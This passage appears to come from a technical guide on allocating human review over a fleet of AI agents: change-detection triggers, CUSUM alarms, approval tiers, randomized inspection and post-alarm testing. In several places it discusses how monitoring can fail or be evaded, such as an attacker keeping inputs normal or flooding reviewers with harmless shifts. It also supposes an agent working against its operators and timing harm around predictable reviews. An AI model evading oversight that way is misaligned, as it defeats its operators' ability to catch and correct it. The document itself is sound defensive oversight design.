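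The formulas predicted much of this. For Nebraska, *h* is about 0.018, so reviewing everything should take about 760 rounds and uniform sampling at 1% about 76,000, close to what Cao measured.

The gap between the trigger and the review-history rules is harder to interpret. At a 1% budget, the unavoidable wait is 100 rounds, but the best review-history rule in Nebraska took about 2,900 rounds longer than the trigger. At 0.2%, the unavoidable wait is 500 rounds and the difference was about 15,800. Both differences were around 30 times the theorem's lower bound, and Cao leaves open whether a better rule could close the gap. A rule that reached the lower bound at 0.2% would be only about 1.5 times slower than the trigger. The trigger's advantage over uniform sampling is much better supported, because it follows directly from how few reviews uniform sampling produces.

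Cao gave the review-history rules some help by supplying California's exact error rate and reporting the best of three designs after seeing the results. But Cao also selected states for the income task based on both their error rates and how far their inputs had moved, which helped the trigger. The comparison therefore shows how well the trigger works when harm comes with a visible shift, but not how often the two occur together.

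### Harm without a shift, and shifts without harm

To test the trigger without a visible shift, Cao kept drawing people from California but flipped a random share of the outcomes between right and wrong. The commuting model's error rate rose to 39.4% while its inputs stayed the same. The table shows how many of the 500 runs produced no alarm within 200,000 rounds. The hybrid in the last column combines an input trigger with a review-history rule.

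| Budget | Uniform sampling | Input trigger | Review-history rule | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 364 | 411 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 485 | 493 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 500 | 2 | 49 |

At the smallest budget, the trigger and uniform sampling both missed the change in every run. Uniform sampling would have needed about 1.27 million rounds to detect it. The two performed similarly at every budget because, even on normal inputs, the trigger goes off by chance often enough to use most of its budget. When it has nothing to detect, it therefore samples randomly in bursts. On the income task, the trigger missed the change in 153, 316 and 458 runs as the budget shrank.

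An organisation that replaced uniform sampling with this trigger would therefore detect invisible harm almost as quickly, as long as the trigger still used its review budget in quiet periods. If it fired only on real shifts, nobody would review the actions between them.

The review-history rule did well here because errors were common. When 39% of predictions are wrong, a few reviews are enough to raise suspicion. It would take about a hundred reviews to raise suspicion about the fleet's bad agent.

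The trigger requested too many reviews after harmless shifts. Washington, DC, looked about as different from California as South Dakota did, and the trigger requested reviews of 99.8% to 99.9% of the predictions there, even though the income model's error rate fell to 14.9%. For the commuting model in Alaska, where the error rate was also below the limit, it requested over 99.9%. The reviews worked, with no false alarms in any of the 500 Alaskan runs at any budget, but they never stopped because the baseline remained Californian and every block of Alaskans looked unusual. Cao had set the trigger's budget using Californian data, and nothing limited the reviews after a change.

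That comes to nearly 200,000 reviews, or 400 days of the fleet's entire review budget, to establish that nothing was wrong. Staff couldn't follow the rule even for a day. If the 20 refund agents got a harmless new tool, reviewing all their actions would take 10,000 reviews a day, twenty times what the staff can do.

The amount of this waste depends on how many shifts are harmful, which varied widely between tasks in the census data. The commuting model exceeded its limit in 46 of the 50 places Cao considered. Cao also prepared a third task, predicting who had public health insurance, but dropped it before testing any detector because no state exceeded the limit by the required two percentage points. A trigger on a new state would therefore nearly always have been right for commuting but almost never useful for insurance.

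### Hybrid and reset rules

Cao added the hybrid after seeing the input trigger fail on unchanged inputs. The hybrid splits the budget equally between the input trigger and a rule based on review history, and people review any prediction that either one selects. All the review results feed a single alarm. After harmful shifts with visible changes, the hybrid's average delay was between 0.5% shorter and 2.4% longer than that of the input trigger with the full budget, so halving the trigger's budget barely affected the delay.

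When the inputs didn't change, the hybrid found most of what the trigger had missed. On the income task, it failed in 4 of 500 runs at the smallest budget and in none at larger budgets. It generally took nearly twice as long as a review-history rule with the whole budget, as expected, since half the budget doubles the wait between reviews. After a harmless shift, it wasted as many reviews as the trigger alone.

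For the fleet, the review-history half would be a much weaker fallback. With 250 reviews a day spread over all agents, reviewers would wait an average of 80 days to see a harmful action from the bad agent. It is still worth having because, without it, the agent might never be reviewed if the trigger doesn't go off.

The reset variant deals with harmless shifts. While people are reviewing everything, it runs a second test for evidence that the error rate is below the limit. Once that evidence is strong enough and people have reviewed at least about 2,700 predictions, the new inputs become the baseline and the intensive review stops. The reset keeps any evidence already gathered towards an alarm. In Washington, DC, it reduced the reviews from nearly all of the 200,000 predictions to about 2%, with no false alarms. In the second half of the period, the share reviewed was below the nominal budget.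 The reset didn't delay any alarm after a harmful shift, but Cao tried it only on the income task. The guarantee also doesn't cover a shift that is harmless at first and harmful later. The early reviews still count as evidence of a low error rate, so the reset may wrongly accept the new baseline.

Even with a reset, a harmless shift used between 3,500 and 4,300 reviews, which is seven to nine days of the fleet's review capacity. Clearing a shifted agent still takes many reviews when harm is rare. By the rule of three, showing that its harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean reviews, or six days. If one shift in ten were harmful, the fleet would use 54 days of reviews to clear nine harmless shifts for each harmful one. Uniform sampling would find a single bad agent in 40 days.

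The organisation can avoid most of that reviewing by accepting weaker evidence that a shift is harmless. To catch agents as bad as the one in the example, it needs to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, which takes only 300 clean reviews. Clearing nine harmless shifts would then use about five and a half days of reviews. Agents with a lower harm rate could still pass, and the organisation would have to find them some other way.

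### The fleet's bad agent

The automated monitor's flags are another signal that requires no human review. If the bad agent's flag rate rises from 1% to 3%, a CUSUM on its flags raises an alarm in about 1.4 days, while random review takes 40 days to hit one of its harmful actions. The agent takes about 7 harmful actions before the CUSUM alarm and 200 before random review catches one. About a third of its flagged actions are harmful, so a perfect reviewer would need to read about three of them to find a harmful one.

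The difference grows when reviewers miss more. At a catch rate of 13.6%, uniform sampling takes 294 days. The alarm still takes 1.4 days because it doesn't depend on reviewers. The number of flagged actions they have to read rises only to about 22.

All of this works only if the flag rate rises when the harm starts. The bad agent takes five harmful actions a day, so if the monitor flags those and nothing else changes, the flag rate rises only to 2% and the alarm takes about five days. To reach 3%, the fault must also make some acceptable actions look suspicious. If the monitor flags none of the new harm and the agent otherwise behaves as usual, the CUSUM will never detect it, and the organisation is back to a 40-day wait.

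Uniform sampling is also a weak baseline. If the monitor flags the harmful actions, reviewers could check a random 500 of the fleet's flagged actions each day without any change detector. They would see about half of the bad agent's five harmful actions a day and find the first in about ten hours. The CUSUM is slower because it must accumulate evidence that the rate has changed, while a reviewer needs only one bad action.

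A trigger is more valuable when the monitor flags signs of a problem but not the harmful actions themselves. Suppose an attacker's instructions make an agent run odd-looking but harmless commands, which the monitor flags, and also alter invoices, which it doesn't. Reviewers who read only flagged actions would never find an altered invoice, but an alarm on the flag rate would still go off in 1.4 days. If reviewers then read a random sample of all the agent's actions, they would find an altered invoice after about 100 reviews.

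Triggers lose most of their advantage when harm is spread thinly across the fleet. If the fleet's harm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, uniform sampling finds a harmful action in two days. Even if the monitor flags all the new harm, the fleet's daily flags rise only from 1,000 to 1,090, and a daily control chart takes slightly over two days on average to raise an alarm.

A trigger on a known context shift can direct extra reviews to the affected agents at once. On an ordinary day, uniform sampling gives the 20 refund agents about 50 of the 500 reviews. If 100 of the 500 were reserved for them when they get the new tool, and the other 400 were spread evenly over the fleet, they would receive about 140. If 1 in 100 of their actions became harmful, the average time to find the first one would fall from two days to about 17 hours. That is a useful gain, though far smaller than in Cao's experiments,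 because the organisation can't review everything these agents do. If the tool turned out to be fine, the other 180 agents would have lost a fifth of their reviews for a day.

### What tests on agents have measured

The closest work on AI agents concerns a different problem, estimating how often an agent succeeds. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared ways of choosing which runs people should check when an AI judge has already graded them all. Uniform checks gave an estimate with only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation. A two-stage design, which used a first round of checks to decide where to concentrate the second, reduced that gap to about 2% in the largest simulation.

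*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) found a similarly modest benefit in a synthetic test, where choosing audits adaptively cut total cost by about 10% at the same accuracy. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) reports much larger gains from choosing extra test runs where existing logs have little data, but its agents played simple simulated games and drove simulated cars. It too measured how accurately the audits estimated performance.

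These results are consistent with Cao's. When success and failure are both common, almost any run is informative, so uniform sampling wastes few reviews. But when the goal is to find a recent change in one agent out of 200, nearly all random reviews go to the other 199. An organisation therefore has good reason to use uniform reviews to estimate its harm rate accurately and triggers to get early warning.

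*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a setting closer to everyday oversight. Its method uses an AI system's confidence scores to choose which decisions an expert should check, and keeps the share of errors that escape review below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but it assumes that the expert is always right. The method also varies the number of audits to meet the limit, whereas the fleet has a fixed number of reviews.

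Cao's results may not carry over to agents unchanged. The census models were wrong for at least one person in seven, while the fleet's harm rate is 1 in 10,000. Cao drew each person independently, but an agent's actions depend on one another. The census shifts were sudden and permanent, and nobody was trying to hide them. An attacker who knew about a trigger could keep an agent's inputs looking normal, or cause a series of harmless shifts to use up the reviewers' time.

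An organisation could test a trigger on its own agents with fairly little effort. It can already calculate how long uniform sampling takes to catch a fault, so it needs to measure only the trigger. It could add known faults to copies of old logs, replay them through the detector and record when each alarm comes, then do the same with harmless changes of tool or model. When the waits are as different as 1.4 and 40 days, ten faults would probably be enough to show which method is faster for faults of that kind, but not how often real faults come with a visible shift. To estimate that, the organisation would have to examine past incidents and the harm found in its random reviews.

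## Dividing reviews between alarms, high-stakes actions and random checks

A later alarm cannot undo an irreversible action, so the first step in dividing up human review is to decide which actions need a person's approval in advance and how much reviewer time those approvals will take. The remaining time can go to alarms, individual actions that look worth checking, and a minimum number of randomly chosen actions.

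### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

According to Partnership on AI, how much checking an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's *affordances*, meaning what its design lets it do. Stakes are high when an agent handles sensitive personal or financial data, changes critical code or sends messages that could create legal liability. They are low when it schedules meetings or summarises documents. An agent has wide affordances if it chooses and combines its own tools or remembers earlier sessions. Its mistakes are then more likely to be subtle or to build up over many steps.

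For the fleet, stakes and reversibility give four tiers:

| | Hard to undo | Easy to undo |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Large payments, deleted customer records, messages that commit the company: a person approves first | Changes to critical code that engineers can roll back: review the same day |
| Low stakes | Routine emails, small refunds: monitor, alarms and random checks | Drafts and summaries: random checks |

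The organisation can then move an agent between tiers based on its affordances. For example, it might set a lower payment limit for an agent that picks its own tools than for one that follows a fixed procedure.

The top tier has to be small, or approvals would use up the whole review budget. Suppose the organisation sets its limits so that 50 actions a day need approval, and allows ten minutes for each. These approvals take as much time as 100 ordinary reviews. Each of the six reviewers gets about eight requests a day, which is few enough to read properly.

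Whether this is a good use of 100 reviews depends on how large the rare mistakes are. If reviewers spent the same time on randomly chosen flagged actions, they would find about one harmful action a day. If that is typically a recoverable $810 overpayment, approvals need to stop one $24,300 mistake a month to do equally well. An organisation whose agents can't make a mistake that large should give approvals a smaller share of its reviews, or none.

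Many actions are neither fully reversible nor fully irreversible. Partnership on AI describes actions through other companies' systems as conditionally reversible. For example, a booking may be free to cancel until the evening. Reviewing it at three in the afternoon could save the whole cost, but the next morning might be too late to save any of it.

### What a review is worth

Reviewers usually work through a queue sorted by risk, with the most suspicious action at the top. But a suspicious action may be one that nobody can do anything about, while a slightly suspicious one may be easy to stop. The value of a review per minute is better expressed as

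value = chance of harm × size of the harm × share a reviewer can still prevent or repair / minutes needed

Three flagged actions from the fleet show the difference. The second column of figures combines the size of the harm with the share of it that a reviewer can still affect.

| Flagged action | Chance of harm | Money a review could still save | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
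| $5,000 payment sent yesterday | 20% | $100 | 5 | $4 |
| Refund by an agent with the new tool | 10% | $16,200 | 5 | $324 |
| $5,000 invoice run due tomorrow | 4% | $5,000 | 10 | $20 |

A queue sorted by risk would put yesterday's payment first, although it is the least valuable of the three to review. Reviewing the refund is so valuable because a wrong refund probably means a fault that will repeat. If 20 more overpayments of $810 would follow before evening, finding this one could prevent all of them. Anyone who counted only this refund, which has already been paid, would rank it near the bottom.

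The formula comes from *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to AI answers that people check before users see them. The researchers built a benchmark of 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and each of the others had a deliberate error, such as a changed number, a reversed direction or an overstated scope.

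They measured the *wrong-answer exposure ratio*, which is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, and *post-repair residual exposure*, which is the share still wrong after review. They counted a review as repairing an answer only if the source material determines what the correction should be. A changed number is repairable because the right number is in the table, but an overstated scope isn't, because there are many ways to restate it.

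When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by value left 60.0%. The lowest possible share was 60%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. But a reviewer could repair about 43 of the errors selected by risk and about 102 of those selected by value. The table shows the share of wrong answers remaining after repair.

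| Share of answers reviewed | Ranked by risk | Ranked by value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The size of this advantage is weak evidence about real reviewers, because the main test involved no human review. Park and colleagues set the repairability of each error type by hand, and error type also largely determined whether a repair counted. When they raised their repairability inputs by 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, the advantage disappeared. The benchmark does show that two queues can catch the same number of errors but leave very different amounts of damage.

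However, when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the value ranking left 66.8% of the total unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for the risk ranking, because many of the severe errors were hard to repair. In one run at 20% capacity, it left every overstated scope unreviewed. For an agent, the share a reviewer can still affect should therefore include what the reviewer can do besides correcting the action. A reviewer who can't reverse a payment may still be able to suspend the agent or warn the customer.

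For the fleet, the monitor still supplies the chance of harm in the formula, so a queue ranked by value has the same blind spots as one ranked by risk.

### Checking work that other steps depend on

Some mistakes matter mainly because other agents use them. If one agent maintains a price list that 40 others read, a wrong price can produce thousands of wrong invoices, though the edit itself looks trivial. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, describe a way to place a limited number of checks in a group of agents that use one another's work. They give each step a weight:

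weight = rounds since the last check on that agent × number of steps the output can affect, including its own

A step's weight carries over to every later step that depends on it, up to the next check. The method places each check where it removes the most carried-over weight.

In an example chain of five steps, all done by agents last checked equally long ago, the steps have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Checking the first step keeps a weight of 5 from reaching the four later steps, a gain of 5 × 4 = 20. Checking the second keeps a combined weight of 5 + 4 = 9 from reaching the three steps after it, a gain of 9 × 3 = 27. The gains for the remaining steps are 24, 14 and 0, so the second step is the best place for a single check. At that point there is some work to inspect, and most of the steps that could inherit a mistake are still to come.

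Wang and colleagues made a fifth of the agents in each group feed false information to the others. On reasoning problems, this cut accuracy from 92% to 39%. Checking 40% of the candidate steps brought accuracy back to 86% when the method picked the steps and 82% when they were picked at random, a difference of about six questions in 150. On open-ended research tasks, the method scored 0.902 and random checking scored 0.821. In a separate set of coordination tasks, removing the time since the last check from the weight lowered the average score from 0.821 to 0.758, and removing the number of affected steps lowered it to 0.793.

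More checking also produced more false reports. In groups with no false information, checkers wrongly condemned about 5% of reasoning runs and 6% of research runs when they checked 40% of the steps, and 12% and 16% when they checked every step. These checkers were AI models, and people may make fewer false reports. The fleet's review share is also 80 times smaller than 40%, so the exact placement method is less useful to the fleet than the principle behind it. When the organisation estimates the harm an action could do, it can include the harm that later steps would inherit, which would move an edit to the shared price list well up the queue.

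### Spreading random checks across tasks

Random reviews also serve to estimate how common harm is, and an organisation may want a separate estimate for each kind of work, such as refunds, emails and code. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human labels among tasks that an AI model has already judged. The best number of labels for a task is proportional to

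√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

Difficulty here means the variation in people's answers that the AI model's predictions can't account for, even when used as well as possible. A task that matters nine times as much gets three times as many labels, and one whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many. The method is related to Neyman allocation but doesn't require knowing the difficulties in advance. After each label, it updates its estimates and assigns the next label to the task where it would reduce the error most per unit of cost.

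Ye and colleagues set each task's estimated difficulty cautiously high, with a larger margin for tasks that have few labels, so that the rule still assigns reviews to tasks where reviewers have found nothing so far.

The method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 4.5% fewer labels on a real survey of 68 questions, and up to 22.7% fewer on synthetic data. The hardest survey question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, but the square root reduces that to a threefold difference, so the saving was small. For a floor of 100 reviews a day, 4.5% is about five reviews, which hardly justifies new software. The rule is still useful for dividing reviews roughly by hand when some tasks matter far more than others. It should apply only to the floor, because it minimises the error of the estimates and ignores how much harm reviewers miss.

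### The square-root rule for suspects

A square root also appears in a problem closer to catching harm. Suppose exactly one of *N* agents is bad, and *p* is the probability that a given agent is the one. Reviewers repeatedly pick an agent at random, choosing this agent with probability *q* each time, and they recognise the bad agent whenever they pick it. If this agent is the bad one, finding it takes 1/*q* checks on average. The overall average is therefore the sum over all agents of

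*p*/*q*

and the aim is to make that sum as small as possible while the *q*s add up to 1. At the best allocation, moving a little probability from one agent to another can't help, so the benefit of a slightly larger *q* must be the same for every agent. That benefit is *p*/*q*², which means that *q* must be proportional to √*p*. William Press published this result in 2009, with airport screening as his main example, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*.

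Suppose one of 100 agents is bad, and there is a 50% chance that it is among 10 suspects. Each suspect then has a 5% chance of being the bad one, and each of the other 90 agents has a 0.56% chance. A suspect is nine times as likely to be bad as any other agent, so the rule picks it three times as often.

| Rule | Checks if a suspect is bad | Checks if another agent is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
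| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional to suspicion | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Square root of suspicion | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Checking agents in proportion to suspicion does no better on average than ignoring suspicion. Reviewers quickly find the bad agent if it is one of the ten suspects, but half the time it isn't, and they keep rechecking the same ten innocent agents.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are right, which Scientific American's *Face Value* calls "a tall order in its own right", but it still works fairly well when they are wrong. If the ten suspects were in fact no more likely to be bad than anyone else, square-root checking would take 112 checks on average, compared with 164 for proportional checking.

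A stronger assumption is that reviewers keep no record of which agents they have checked. If one check were enough to identify a bad agent, reviewers with a record could check each agent once, starting with the suspects, and find the bad one after about 30 checks. In the fleet, one check isn't enough. If 1 in 100 of the bad agent's actions is harmful, a review of one action will usually find nothing. Square-root checking then takes 8,000 reviews on average, and the best possible ordering, which also has to return to the same agents repeatedly, takes about 7,100. Press likewise found that his rule comes closer to the best ordering as recognition becomes less reliable. If some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others, agents whose faults are hard to see need more checks. The best weights are then proportional to √(*p*/*s*), where *s* is the chance of recognising the harm in one check.

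The organisation can use this rule to weight the fleet's random floor after a context shift. If it thinks that the 20 agents with the new refund tool are each nine times as likely to be faulty as the others, it can pick each of them three times as often. Those 20 agents would then receive 25 of 100 random reviews instead of 10, leaving 75 for the other 180.

### Why some reviews should be unpredictable

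So far, the harmful agent has behaved the same way whatever the reviewers do. That assumption is reasonable when the harm comes from misreading an order form, but an attacker may choose when and how to act after learning the review schedule. An AI agent working against its operators could do the same, though most of the trouble OpenAI found in its own agents came from eagerness to finish the task.

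Game theorists have studied this problem since arms-control talks in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the results. An inspector can't check everything, and the other side gains from breaking a rule only when nobody is checking. The other side can avoid predictable checks, so the inspector's best strategy is to choose at random what to check.

Suppose reviewers can examine an agent's work on one day out of five, and an attacker who controls the agent can do harm once a day until caught. If the attacker knows that review always falls on Monday, it can do harm undetected on the other four days. If reviewers pick the day at random, an attacker who starts on the first day is equally likely to succeed 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times before the review, so the average falls from four to two without any extra reviews. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014)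 proves that when discovery ends the game without further penalty, every possible set of review dates should be equally likely.

A penalty makes deterrence possible. If a violation gains *g* when nobody catches it and costs *L* when somebody does, it stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches

*g*/(*g* + *L*)

Reviewers check 0.5% of the fleet's actions. If those actions were chosen uniformly at random and reviewers caught every bad one they checked, the reviews would deter only someone who stood to lose at least 199 times what they could gain. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the bad actions they checked, the loss would have to be about 1,470 times the gain. It isn't clear what an AI agent would count as a loss, or whether it would respond to one.

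The formula also supports checking valuable actions more often, since a larger gain needs a higher chance of review. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work this out in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* for people who might make false claims for benefits or credit. If the total penalty is the same, a claim worth twice as much needs twice the chance of an audit to make lying pointless. They also prove that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims. Cao's triggers benefited from reacting to the inputs, but the shifts in those tests didn't depend on who was checking.

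The organisation can disclose the review probabilities, as long as nobody can predict the individual draws. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), written with hospitals and banks in mind, argues that an audit policy should work even when everyone knows it. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who publicly commits to a random schedule does better than one who doesn't, because the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain and breaks them at every opportunity once they run out. The organisation should therefore never let it become obvious that the day's reviews are finished. It can do this by waiting until the day has ended, then drawing the random sample from everything the agents did.

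Ranking by value is predictable too, so some reviews of flagged actions should also come from a lottery.

### Splitting the fleet's 500 reviews

The table gives a starting point. The last two columns show how the split should change in response to what reviewers find.

| Use | Reviews a day | Reason | If alarms prove mostly false | If random checks find unflagged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 (50 decisions of ten minutes) | Later review can't undo these actions | 100 | 100 |
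| Alarms and context shifts | 100 | Enough for five alarms, or for one change like the refund tool | 40 | 60 |
| Flagged actions | 200 | Most known harm is here | 240 | 140 |
| Random floor | 100 | Only these reviews are independent of the monitor and the detectors | 120 | 200 |

The alarm share is larger than alarms require on an average day. If the organisation sets its thresholds so that one alarm in five is real, the fleet gets about one alarm every two days. At 20 reviews per alarm, that uses about ten reviews a day. The rest is for days when several alarms come together or a group of agents gets a new tool. Any alarm reviews left over by late afternoon should go to flagged actions, so on most days reviewers will read well over 200 flagged actions.

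Of the 200 reviews for flagged actions, 150 could go to the actions with the highest value and 50 to a lottery among the other 850. Even if the ranking were no better than chance, perfect reviewers would see about two of the fleet's ten daily harmful actions. If all 500 reviews went to flagged actions, they would see five. Using the other 300 reviews to protect against irreversible mistakes, sudden changes and monitor failures would in that case mean missing about three more harmful actions a day. An organisation with a well-tested monitor and few irreversible actions could reasonably move some of those 300 reviews to flagged actions.

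Keeping the random floor means giving up about one of those three, since 100 more flagged actions would contain one harmful action on average. In return, random checks can reveal a widespread problem that the monitor misses. If 1 in 1,000 of the fleet's actions became harmful without any flags, perfect reviewers would find the first after about ten days. Random checks are very poor at finding isolated misses. If the monitor missed one harmful action a day, reviewers would take 1,000 days on average to find one.

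Reviewers must finish the floor of random checks even on busy days. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) warns that estimates can become biased when some sampled items never get a verdict and the chance of missing one depends on the classifier's score. If reviewers ran out of time and skipped the random actions that looked harmless, the remaining sample would make the fleet seem more dangerous than it is. On a day with ten alarms, reviewers should therefore make room for the extra reviews by checking fewer flagged actions.

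Reviewers also differ in which actions they can check. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models auditors who can each examine only some kinds of violation, such as financial or privacy breaches. If only two of the fleet's six reviewers understand payments, all payment approvals, refund alarms and random payment checks have to fit within the roughly 166 reviews those two can do in a day.

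The organisation can conclude that alarms are mostly false if, for instance, no more than two of the last 30 were real, since that would happen less than 5% of the time if the true share were one in five. It should then raise the thresholds, which delays real alarms only slightly, and move 60 reviews elsewhere. It should keep some alarm reviews because they can uncover harm that the monitor doesn't flag.

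A larger change is needed when reviewers find a harmful action in the random floor that the monitor didn't flag. Finding one within the first 100 days is between six and seven times as likely if the monitor misses ten harmful actions a day as if it misses one. The monitor may be missing as much harm as it catches, and the ranked queue depends on its scores, so the queue should shrink while the floor doubles.

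The extra 100 random reviews will do the most good on actions similar to the first harmful one found. If that was an altered invoice, and the agents change 5,000 invoices a day, ten unflagged harmful changes would be 1 in 500. Reviewers checking 100 random invoice changes a day would find another in about five days, compared with 100 days if they spread those reviews over the whole fleet. The original 100 reviews should still cover all types of action, as with Cao's hybrid trigger, because the next fault may not involve invoices.

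## What to do when an alarm sounds

At four o'clock on Tuesday, the detector raises an alarm about the 20 refund agents. Somebody has to decide what the agents may do in the meantime, whether they are doing harm, and what to change if they are. A sensible order is:

1. Limit what the agents can do, and save their logs.
2. Estimate when the change began.
3. Review randomly chosen actions from the period since then, until the results point clearly one way.
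4. Restore the agents' permissions, repair the fault, or keep the limits and go on looking.
5. Reset the detector.

The limits should take effect before the reviews begin, because one person needs 100 minutes for 20 reviews, and the refund agents would take about 700 more actions in that time. The limits should also interrupt as little work as possible, since perhaps four alarms in five are false. Suspending all 20 agents would stop their work at every false alarm, while holding refunds over $100 for approval would catch the $900 refund and let most of the work continue. Reviewers should sample only actions from before the limits took effect, because the limits stop agents from issuing large refunds, including wrong ones.

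### When the change began

CUSUM already estimates when the change began, which is the last time its total was zero. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) uses this estimate to select the observations for learning the new behaviour.

A running sum of the same scores that never resets shows why this works. The evidence for a change just after a given action is the sum of all later scores, which equals the latest running sum minus the running sum at that action. The evidence is therefore strongest for a change just after the running sum was lowest, as *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows. CUSUM's total is the running sum's height above its lowest point so far, so the last zero marks that point. In the earlier six-action example, the total was last at zero after action 1, so the estimated change begins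 with action 2.

When the flag rate goes from 1% to 3%, the estimate of when the change happened is typically off by about a hundred actions. It is too early if a chance flag had already raised the total before the change, and too late if the total returned to zero after the change. A hundred actions is about five hours of work for one agent, but less than 15 minutes for the 20 refund agents together.

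Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, give a range for when the change began. Their method works with any detector. It tests every moment up to the alarm as a possible starting point and keeps those the test doesn't reject. A 95% range contains the true start at least 95% of the time if the alarm came after a real change. They prove that no such range can extend this guarantee to false alarms if the detector has a finite average run length, because such a detector sometimes raises an alarm before anything has changed, and then no past moment is the right answer. Reviewers therefore can't use the range to judge whether an alarm is real.

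That method needs some knowledge of normal behaviour. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove this requirement in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*. For each possible starting point, they rank every later observation among those since that point. If the agents changed at that point and have behaved consistently since, each new observation is equally likely to rank anywhere. A run of high ranks suggests that the change came later, and a similar test run backwards in time rules out starting points that are too late. The method assumes that the order of observations on either side of the change carries no information, so its results could be wrong if flags cluster.

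People looking for bad refunds to reverse can skip actions before the earliest possible start of the change, since those are probably unaffected. Actions after the latest possible start are the best ones to sample because they almost certainly reflect the new behaviour.

### Deciding in about 20 reviews

Reviewers don't have to fix the size of the sample in advance. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose that 5% of the refund agents' flagged actions are normally harmful, and that 25% would be after a bad change. Each review of a flagged action adds a score, calculated as in CUSUM:

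harmful: ln(0.25/0.05) = +1.609

acceptable: ln(0.75/0.95) = −0.236

For a 5% chance of error each way, reviewers confirm a bad change when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 and dismiss the alarm when it reaches −2.944. They can confirm after the first two actions if both are harmful, or dismiss after the first 13 if all are acceptable. When results are mixed, one harmful action cancels nearly seven acceptable ones.

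After a bad change, the average review adds 0.25 × 1.609 − 0.75 × 0.236 = 0.225 to the total. If nothing is wrong, it subtracts 0.144. The test ends on the right side 95% of the time and on the wrong side 5% of the time, so on average it has to cover 0.9 × 2.944 = 2.65. The average number of reviews is then

to confirm a bad change: 2.65/0.225 ≈ 12

to dismiss a false alarm: 2.65/0.144 ≈ 18

These are Wald's approximations, which ignore how far the last review usually carries the total past the limit. The exact averages are about 14 and 20. Most alarms are false, so the fleet allows 20 reviews per alarm. About one false alarm in nine takes more than 29 reviews, so the organisation should set a maximum of, say, 40, and keep the limits in place if the test is still undecided at that point.

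The scores have to allow for the reviewers' catch rate. Reviewers who recognise 60% of harmful actions would mark 3% of flagged actions as harmful in normal times and 15% after a bad change. With scores based on those figures, Wald's averages rise to about 21 and 33 reviews. Keeping the original scores would save reviews, but the test would dismiss more than a third of bad changes.

Reviewers must sample from the flagged actions at random, because reviewing only the most suspicious ones would make a healthy agent look bad. The test also can't detect harm that the monitor doesn't flag, so some of the day's unused alarm reviews could go to unflagged actions by the same agents.

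### Carrying on, handing over or rolling back

Drift2Act, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, published in March, automates the decision for image classifiers. It watches for changes in the inputs, in the model's uncertainty, and in how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. These signals determine how many labels the system buys. A label is the correct answer for one input, so it plays the part of a review. Drift2Act draws the inputs to label at random from a recent window and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in that window:

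*U* = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²*n*²/(6*δ*)) / (2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of labels and *δ* is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong for that window. The bound holds for every *n* at once, so the system can request more labels whenever the result is unclear. If *U* is within the limit, the model stays in use, with at most a correction that takes little effort. If *U* is above the limit, the system hands inputs over to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a return to an earlier version of the model. If it has rolled back too recently to do so again, it retrains the model instead. Too few labels also lead to a handover, because a small sample gives a high bound even when it contains no errors.

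The drift signals can determine how many inputs people label, but not which ones. If people labelled the strangest inputs, they would measure the error rate among strange inputs, and the bound would no longer apply to the window.

The window should also start at the estimated change. At four o'clock, the refund agents' last 24 hours contain 10,000 actions, but only about 830 came after the change. If 1% of those 830 were harmful, the new harmful actions would make up less than 0.1% of the full 24 hours' actions.

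Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on three image streams: tissue images from several hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles, such as sketches and paintings (DomainNet), and artificially altered photographs. The error rate limit was 20%, and labels arrived 50 steps after the system requested them. A label cost 0.05 units, a rollback 1.5 and retraining 12. Each table cell gives the results for the three streams in the order above.

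| Response to drift | Steps over the limit | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46, 63, 52 | 210, 260, 185 | 3.2, 4.1, 2.6 |
| Hand over uncertain cases | 14, 27, 19 | 160, 205, 148 | 9.8, 12.4, 8.6 |
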